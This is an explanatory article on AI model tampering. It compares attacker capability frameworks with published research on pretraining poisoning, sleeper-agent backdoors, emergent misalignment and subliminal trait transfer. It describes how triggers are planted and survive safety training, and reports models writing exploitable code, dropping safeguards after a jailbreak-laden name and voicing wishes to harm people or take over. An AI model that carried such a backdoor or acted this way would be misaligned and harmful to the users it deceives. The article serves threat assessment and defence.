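# Attacker capability frameworks and the threat of AI model tampering

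## What model tampering is and what it means to grade an attacker

In computer security, model tampering is an unauthorised or secret change to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its training data or its training software that alters how the model behaves. It may make the model perform worse or plant a behaviour that serves whoever made the change. Tampering matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because many people and companies may depend on a single model.

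Attacker capability frameworks describe who could carry out an attack and what it would require. Security specialists use them to decide which threats to defend against first. Tampering has become a test of these frameworks because researchers who study language models with hidden or harmful dispositions now publish methods for building them. Anyone can read the papers, but it is harder to tell whether a reader could apply the methods to a model that other people use. That depends largely on which part of the model's development the reader can access.

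### How developers make a language model, and where someone could alter it

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to text. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the public internet. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant.

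Fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on chosen material, comes next. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the model on example answers written by people. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as the reward. Developers use these later steps partly to curb harmful output.

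Developers then release the model. Some publish the weights, which anyone can download, run and change. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and receive answers. Some of these developers also let customers fine-tune their own variant. Other companies build products on top of released models, often after more fine-tuning. Several organisations may therefore work on a model between the collection of its training data and the finished product.

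| Stage | What someone could alter | What that person has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public text that the developer later collects | A website or public code repository |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, preference ratings and other small data sets | Usually the developer's private data |
| Training software | The code that runs the training | The developer's internal systems |
| Storage and deployment | The finished weights, up to replacing the whole model | The servers that hold or run the model |
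| Reuse | A model that an outside party offers to others | A place from which other developers take models |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), regard two kinds of training data, public text and fine-tuning data, as the main points of attack. Public text is the easiest to reach but the hardest to use precisely, because an outsider cannot control whether it passes the developer's filters, ends up in the training run, or has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data offers more control, but most of it is private, so an attacker generally needs a position inside the company. There are exceptions, such as when developers train models on their users' ratings.

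Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the finished weights, because developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and log its error at each one, so a sudden jump stands out. In an essay that preceded the report, however, Banerjee wrote that he would not be surprised if hurried developers didn't check these records. Replacing the whole model with a doctored one is more serious, since it bypasses every safeguard on the data. Developers can detect this with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone has changed the file.

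### Poisoning, backdoors and misaligned models built on purpose

Data poisoning is tampering with a model by placing examples in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself. Both can produce a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a rare phrase or a feature of the setting, such as signs that code belongs to a government agency. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so a tester who does not know it may ask thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong. Tampering can also work without a trigger, for instance by giving every answer on some subject a political slant, but a slant that is always present is easier to find.

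Jailbreaks and prompt injection, two well-known attacks on language models, fall outside the definition because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection inserts instructions into text that the model processes.

Misalignment construction is the deliberate training of a model to have a harmful or hidden disposition. Researchers call a model built this way for study a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The case for the practice goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The post raised the concern that models might behave well in training and pursue other goals once in use, and noted that nobody had strong evidence for or against this. A model that deceived its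 testers well enough would pass their tests, so the post proposed studying models that researchers know to be deceptive because they trained them to be.

According to the post, researchers can vary these models' training to see what causes the failure, and can check whether a safety method removes a bad disposition or only appears to. They can also show companies and governments evidence that argument alone does not supply. The post cites the scientific agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. It also acknowledges that demonstrations differ in strength. In the weakest, a model misbehaves because someone trained it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. In the strongest, it misbehaves although its developers tried to prevent it.

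By 2026 the practice was routine enough to have benchmarks. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for auditing models on a common set of models with implanted behaviours. These models were meant not to reveal the behaviour when simply asked, because that would make them too easy to audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for such models, including that they show the implanted behaviour reliably when the trigger is present and stay about as capable as the model they came from. An attacker would want all of these qualities too, including the preserved capability, because a tampered model that had become noticeably worse at conversation would not stay in service for long. But research models do not necessarily have these qualities. *How to train your model organism* lists at least six earlier studies that measured how often the implanted behaviour appeared, and none of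 them explicitly reported general chat ability.

The 2023 post considered whether the research might cause harm. It argued that the models of the day were too weak to do serious damage, that the proposal was only to fine-tune existing models, and that the danger was small as long as nobody released the results. The first argument applied only to models of that time and needs checking again with each new generation. All three arguments concern the models themselves, and the post did not address the possibility that someone else might repeat the method.

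When Anthropic published a study of data poisoning with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, it acknowledged that the results might encourage attackers and gave two main reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, since the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A defender who knows that the attack is practical can look for it. The second is that an attacker's main obstacle is getting poisoned documents into a real training set, rather than the number of documents needed. This is a developer's judgement on its own publication, and the second reason is weaker when an attacker already has a way into the data, because knowing how few documents are enough is then more useful to them.

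### One's own copy and other people's model

In nearly all of this research, the researchers change their own copy of a model, made from open weights or their company's model, that nobody else relies on. A criminal can likewise download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. This creates a more dangerous tool but leaves everyone else's models unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention and class it with misuse. They class model poisoning as a supply-chain attack, in which other developers adopt a maliciously built model and carry its faults into their products.

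Tampering with a model and modifying your own copy may technically be the same act. Both require what the taxonomy calls model control, the ability to change a model's parameters. Anyone who downloads open weights has that control over their own copy. The two differ in who uses the model afterwards and what those people know. An owner who alters a copy and is its only user knows about the change. If the owner uploads that copy for others as an ordinary assistant without disclosing the backdoor, it becomes tampering, even though the weights are the same. The uploader still has to persuade people to use it, which is a different task from altering a model they already trust.

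### What a real attack requires

An attack on a model that other people use has five requirements:

1. **Know-how.** The attacker must understand how to produce the behaviour.
2. **Resources.** The attack takes money, computing power, people and time, in amounts that vary enormously from one method to another.
3. **A route into a model that others use.** The attacker needs write access, meaning the ability to change a model or its training data as opposed to reading or querying it, or else needs others to adopt a model that the attacker has already altered.
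4. **Survival.** The behaviour must last through whatever training the developer does afterwards, and must escape notice in testing.
5. **A way to profit.** The attacker must be able to set off the behaviour somewhere it matters and gain by it, whether in money, intelligence or damage to an opponent.

Anthropic's poisoning study tested only part of what a real attack would require. The researchers found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They had the know-how and resources, and they did not need a route into the training data because they trained the models themselves and added the documents directly. The main experiment tested the models straight after pretraining, so the backdoor did not have to survive the fine-tuning and safety testing that a commercial model goes through. The backdoor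 was also harmless by design, making the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Anthropic notes that someone might use such a trigger to make models fail on particular websites, which would be a nuisance but is unlikely to be profitable.

The experiment did not test the last three requirements, so it does not show that they are hard to meet, and there are signs that one person can sometimes find a way to meet them. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and that users could afterwards get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee's earlier essay describes a different case, in which so much of Pliny's jailbreaking material had accumulated on the social network X that Grok 4, a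 model trained on X data, dropped its safeguards when a user typed Pliny's name with an exclamation mark in front. This case shows that public text can leave a working trigger in a commercial model without any access to the company. But Banerjee regards it as an accident, so it is weak evidence that somebody else could do the same on purpose.

Survival and profit can also conflict. Both of Banerjee's texts open with an imagined attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding assistant so that it writes subtly insecure code for American users. The attack would be enormously valuable because its trigger is so common. For the same reason, Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that someone would have found the backdoor before release. A trigger that depends on one obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would put only code containing that phrase at risk. Profit alone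 can also rule out some attackers. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main attackers because ransomware and theft pay better for less trouble.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security traditionally distinguishes confidentiality (keeping a system secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered), and availability (keeping it running). A thief who copies a model's weights from a developer's servers breaks confidentiality. The thief can now run the model, but the developer's customers notice no change. An employee who adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data breaks integrity. Every customer then receives the altered model, even though no file has left the company.

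Theft requires only read access to the weights, while tampering requires write access somewhere along the way, possibly just to a public web page. As Banerjee points out, a developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly against theft even though someone had already tampered with the model. The best-known guide to attackers on AI developers, *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, deals with theft. According to Banerjee and Aarne, no equivalent framework for tampering maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance on defence. Anyone grading a would-be tamperer therefore has to use a scale designed for another purpose.

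In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any attack that makes a system work against its intended purpose. This includes prompt injection. Tampering is the narrower case in which someone has changed the model, its data or its training software.

### Five things a framework can grade

"How capable is this attacker?" can mean at least five different things, and the established frameworks do not all answer the same one.

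- **Resources.** RAND's operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, grade offensive operations from amateur attempts up to the top-priority operations of leading states.
- **Knowledge.** The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box grade how much an attacker knows about a model's internals, from everything to little or nothing.
- **Access.** The threat models of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, also sort attackers by what they can control or query, such as the training data, the model itself or the documents it reads.
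- **Techniques.** ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit organisation MITRE, lists methods of attack and labels each Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized according to the evidence for it.
- **Effort.** Attack potential, a score that comes from the certification of security products, adds up what a particular attack takes in time, expertise, access and similar factors.

The first three scales describe an attacker and the last two describe an attack. A high grade on one scale does not imply a high grade on another. A foreign intelligence service may have an immense budget but no access to a particular company's training data, while a junior engineer at that company may work with the data every day and have no budget. A student with a published paper and a rented computer may know how to build a backdoored model but have nobody to give it to. None of the five scales directly measures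 whether a planted behaviour would survive the developer's later training, or whether anyone could profit from it if it did.

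## What four published results require of someone who repeats them

Researchers can meet an attack requirement the way an attacker would have to, assume they have met it, or leave it out of the experiment. In data poisoning, for instance, the victim runs the training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. The researchers can then test the poison on that procedure in advance, which an outsider usually can't do.

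Four studies from 2024 and 2025 altered models at different points in training. One team poisoned pretraining text. Another trained a sleeper agent, a model that behaves harmfully only when a trigger is present. A third team fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad example and found that it behaved badly in general. The fourth passed a trait from one model to another through data that seemed unrelated to the trait.

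### Pretraining poison

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of Anthropic's poisoning study. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random among 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

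Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

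The planted gibberish was very different from misalignment, since it serves no harmful aim and any user would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many backdoors can be measured only after the model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a second set of experiments, they continued training an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the trigger made it switch from English to German. This change is more controlled than producing gibberish, but it is still harmless.

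Only the fine-tuning experiments produced dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that the models answered harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the developer's fine-tuning data. The figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish experiments and doesn't measure how many are needed to misalign a model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

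They also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a developer's later training. When they continued pretraining the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They had three such cases and drew no general rule.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor survived, and this time it made the agent issue a harmful command, one that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine.

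At the highest dose, with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded in 92.7 per cent of test cases on the largest model, 51.9 per cent on the middle one and 13.1 per cent on the smallest. With the other kind of trigger, it succeeded in only 10.5 per cent of cases on the largest model. A case counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This criterion favours the attacker, though Hu and colleagues argue that it suits an agent that many people use many times. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models almost never misbehaved, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

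A dose of 0.1 per cent is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the poison in the 250-document experiments. The lowest dose, 0.0005 per cent, is about half a million tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues report that the attack on their largest model still sometimes succeeded at that dose. A harmful backdoor may therefore not need vastly more text than a harmless one, but this rests on one small model and a success rate that is merely above zero.

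Like the earlier team, Hu and colleagues added the poison themselves. Their only stated assumption is that it enters the training data at random positions. Souly and colleagues rely on an earlier argument by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, and so about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used open training set. This supports the claim that attackers have a way to get text into training data, but it doesn't show that anybody could use it to plant a chosen behaviour in a commercial model.

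The attacker's own costs could be low, since the developer pays for the training. An attacker who wanted to test the poison beforehand would have to train models too, and this kind of testing made the researchers' 72 runs expensive. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, and they list this among the reasons why publication carried limited risk. Hu and colleagues published their code.

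### Sleeper agent

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, an early and influential example of the research that *Model Organisms of Misalignment* had proposed the year before. They trained models to write secure code, but to write exploitable code when a detail of the prompt changed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this trigger increased vulnerabilities by as much as fivefold, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

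The team then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably worked. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts resembling it no longer exposed the behaviour.

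A model that writes vulnerable code is much closer to an attack than one that produces gibberish, because vulnerable code in a working product could let an intruder in. The experiment also directly tested whether the behaviour survived safety training. But the researchers chose the model, wrote the data that planted the behaviour, and selected the safety training. They didn't have to get anything past a developer, and nobody used the resulting code. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a malicious one.

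Later results on persistence are more mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors planted during the fine-tuning of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Preference training on clean data deactivated them at all three model sizes shown. In that comparison, the attacker had poisoned only 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples. A behaviour that a team trains in deliberately, with control of the whole data set, may be harder to remove.

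In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the open model Qwen3-8B that worked almost every time before any defence was applied. They then tested a defence for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender adds a known backdoor and trains it out, hoping to remove the hidden one too. Across 115 experiments, adding the known backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the hidden ones, and training it out removed almost all of the rest. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even where the behaviour had gone.

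Attempts to rebuild the original sleeper agents on open Llama models have also had mixed results, and whether the backdoor persisted depended on the model and on details of the training. But Souly and colleagues cite the 2024 study as finding that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, and the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining kept theirs through several rounds of clean training. So a backdoor can survive a developer's later training, but an attacker who doesn't know what that training will be can't rely on the backdoor surviving it.

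The 2024 sleeper agent study used Claude models, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, but some of its training material reached other researchers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the data for a well-known 2025 experiment back to the study.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A model trained on secure code did neither. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

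How often the misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a broader test and found the effect again. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also reproduced it, and found that training on deliberately wrong advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance produced more misalignment than training on insecure code. In one example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

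Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in much smaller models. According to Saxena's *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it occurs in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter can produce it. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, and rank 1 is the smallest kind. Saxena trained three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on the medical data from Turner and colleagues, with 1,247 harmful examples, and between 9.5 and 23.5 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports more than 40 per cent for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after training on wrong advice. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different questions and scoring rules.

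Schreiber and Goldstein, however, tested twelve open models and found the effect in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The kind of training data probably explains much of the disagreement, since their main experiments used insecure code, whereas the small models misbehaved after training on bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results from Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, which showed no misalignment after insecure code and about 42 per cent after bad medical advice. The result is therefore easy to repeat with some data sets and quite hard with others.

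In all these experiments the researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning set and decided when to stop training, but someone who slips bad examples into a developer's data controls neither. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. A careful developer could therefore defeat the attack without knowing about it. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment.

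Good test results after such a repair may not show that the misalignment is gone, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The models looked well behaved on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the setting suggested a coding task, and they did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. The good examples had apparently limited the bad behaviour to certain settings without removing it. Wang and colleagues measured their repair on general questions, so some misalignment may have remained in other settings.

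Nobody has tested how an attacker would get a tampered model to other users, or whether the attacker would profit. A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model changes only a private variant. Most attackers would also gain little from an assistant that openly recommends crime, because users would complain and the developer would withdraw it. The narrow fine-tuning results mainly show that a small, cheap change can cause broad misalignment. The data is also easy to find. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reused the code examples from Betley and colleagues word for word, as Saxena did with the advice data.

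### Trait transfer

Data can change a model even when nothing in it looks wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning; their paper later appeared in *Nature*. They studied distillation, a common way to build a cheaper model by training a student model to imitate a teacher model's output. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait, but a student trained on the remaining data still picked up the trait.

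van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the part of the work that concerns preferences. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, which the team filtered and cut down to 10,000 for the student. Some effects were huge. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on one such set raised the share of answers naming a particular politician as a favourite from about 0.06 per cent to 78 per cent. Other preferences barely moved, and a few animals became less popular after training on their own data. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. The reproduction did not cover misalignment, so it doesn't confirm that a harmful disposition would pass as readily as a taste for pandas.

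Transfer is far stronger when the teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. A teacher acquires its trait when training moves its weights in some direction. If the student starts from the same weights, then, under certain conditions, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction, whatever those outputs are about, and the student picks up the trait too. The same change may not have the same effect in a student with different starting weights, and the trait didn't transfer between unrelated models in their experiments.

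*Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this with a test of an ability rather than a preference. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved its letter counting by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 per cent accuracy in the stronger of two set-ups. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as before. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary for this transfer.

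That now looks too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small open models, changing the starting weights, training data, size and architecture in turn. When the models were identical, 97 per cent of the students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among those was 35 percentage points. When models of the same design differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent beat the controls, typically by less than one point, although one student gained 61 points. Some transfer also occurred between different architectures. The models had no more than about a billion parameters and the trait was a preference for an animal, so it isn't clear what would happen in a large assistant.

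An attacker would therefore do best with a teacher built on the same base model as the target. That base model may be public knowledge if the product is built on open weights, but an outsider normally has no copy of a company's private model to turn into a teacher. The attacker would also have to persuade the developer to train on the teacher's output. The experiments did not test this step, because the experimenters trained the student on the data themselves.

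The trait survived the filter, as the whole design requires, but the filter looked for references to the trait and could not detect a hidden signal. Rewriting the data is a tougher test. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. Tang and colleagues disagree in part. When they replaced the teacher's number sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. These experiments didn't test whether a transferred trait lasts through further training.

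Training sometimes also had a side effect that a tester might well notice. After training on the animal data, Qwen2.5-7B gave a proper answer to questions about its favourite animal only about half the time, down from 99 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues published their code, and van der Weijden and colleagues report that it ran with minimal changes. The reproduction had to use open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning access that the original main experiments used, so a newcomer can repeat the method but not the exact result.

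### The four profiles

In the table, "assumed" means the researchers gave themselves something an attacker would have to obtain, and "untested" means the experiment did not address the requirement. Entries include any follow-up work that changed the assessment.

| | Pretraining poison | Sleeper agent | Narrow fine-tuning | Trait transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Know-how** | Met for gibberish; follow-up work met it for a harmful action | Met | Met, though some data sets work poorly on small models | Met for preferences; outsiders have not confirmed misalignment |
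| **Resources** | Met: 250 documents, with the developer paying for the training | Met, with full control of the fine-tuning | Met: about 6,000 examples, and fewer in later work | Met: about 10,000 filtered outputs and a suitable teacher |
| **Route into a model that others use** | Assumed: the researchers added the documents themselves | Untested | Untested | Assumed: the student's developer trains on the teacher's output |
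| **Survival** | Untested through fine-tuning in the original; met in follow-up models of up to 4 billion parameters | Met against the team's own safety training; later defences often succeeded against similar backdoors | Doubtful: early stopping or a few hundred good examples suppress it, perhaps incompletely | Met against a filter for the trait; untested through later training |
| **Profit** | Untested, and gibberish has little value | Untested, but insecure code could have value | Untested, and open malice would attract attention | Untested |
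| **Released** | Paper only; the follow-up team published code | Paper and some training data, but no weights | Papers and data | Paper and code |

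## RAND's operational capacity levels: grading attackers by resources

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides attempts to steal a model's weights into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the attackers' people, time, money, infrastructure and access. Nevo and colleagues wanted companies and governments to have a shared vocabulary for describing which attackers a "secure" model could withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's work from weights to research secrets, reprints the definitions unchanged.

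### The five levels

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they already have | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure but no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
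| OC3 | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure but no access | Famous criminal groups; well-resourced terrorists; industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
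| OC5 | 1,000 people in similar fields, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as senior researchers, who have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems.

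The levels grade operations rather than the people who run them. A capable group of hackers works at OC2 when it attacks at random and may reach OC3 when it concentrates on one company. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

The figures are rough ceilings. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Each budget covers only the operation in question, so an intelligence agency can reuse tools it has already paid for and spend much less than a newcomer. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale is a simplification, since funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access vary separately. By definition, each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it.

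### From interviews to security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

The team drew on published cases and the experts' help to list 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code and stealing passwords to breaking into buildings and recruiting employees. The team included a vector if they found evidence that it had been used successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

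They then scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. A selection shows how the scores spread:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
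| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores rate the most capable attacker at each level against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A 3 for social engineering therefore does not mean that an amateur has an even chance of stealing a frontier model. The scores are also approximate, partly because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Nevo and colleagues describe each score as a conceptual centre of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and they disregarded experts' claims that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

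Nevo and colleagues describe vectors with the lowest score, 1, as likely infeasible, but that score allows for up to a one in five chance of success. The scores apply to a single operation, and the team warns that many attempts raise the overall likelihood. If each attempt had a one in five chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89 per cent of the time.

The team used the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the matching operational capacity (OC) level. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters scores above 1. For example, bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and a programme against insider threats first appears at SL3. They then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly because defences affect one another.

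RAND defines an SL1 system as one that can likely thwart amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading states. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach. The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight.

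The experts agreed most about weak attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed widely about physical intrusion, espionage and supply chains, and about what states can do in general. Estimates of how easily someone could work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Most experts agreed that attacks specific to AI were highly uncertain.

Experts also broadly agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2 but debated the details of SL3. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper half of the scale is therefore much less certain than the lower half, although the numbers look equally precise throughout.

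### A scale for theft

Nevo and colleagues study only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. They regard protecting a model's integrity as important but outside their scope. They leave out training data poisoning, among other attacks, because it is less likely to be part of a theft. They consider manipulating a model only as a possible step towards stealing weights, for instance where a company relies on an AI model to recognise malicious traffic on its network.

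*Securing AI Model Weights* argues that weights are easier to protect than training data, since developers often collect data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers and so do not fully control it. This is a sensible reason to start with weights when the threat is theft. It works less well for tampering, because the scale then omits the part of the process most exposed to outsiders.

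They also exclude models whose weights are already public, on the grounds that securing a particular copy no longer has any value. That is true for keeping the weights secret, but the integrity of a copy still matters to anyone who builds a product on it.

One of the 38 vectors, deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, comes close to tampering. It includes compromise of chips, software, data annotations and the model itself, and it scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. But like the others, these scores estimate whether the attack would help someone steal the weights. The chance that bad examples from a data supplier would plant a lasting backdoor would need a separate estimate.

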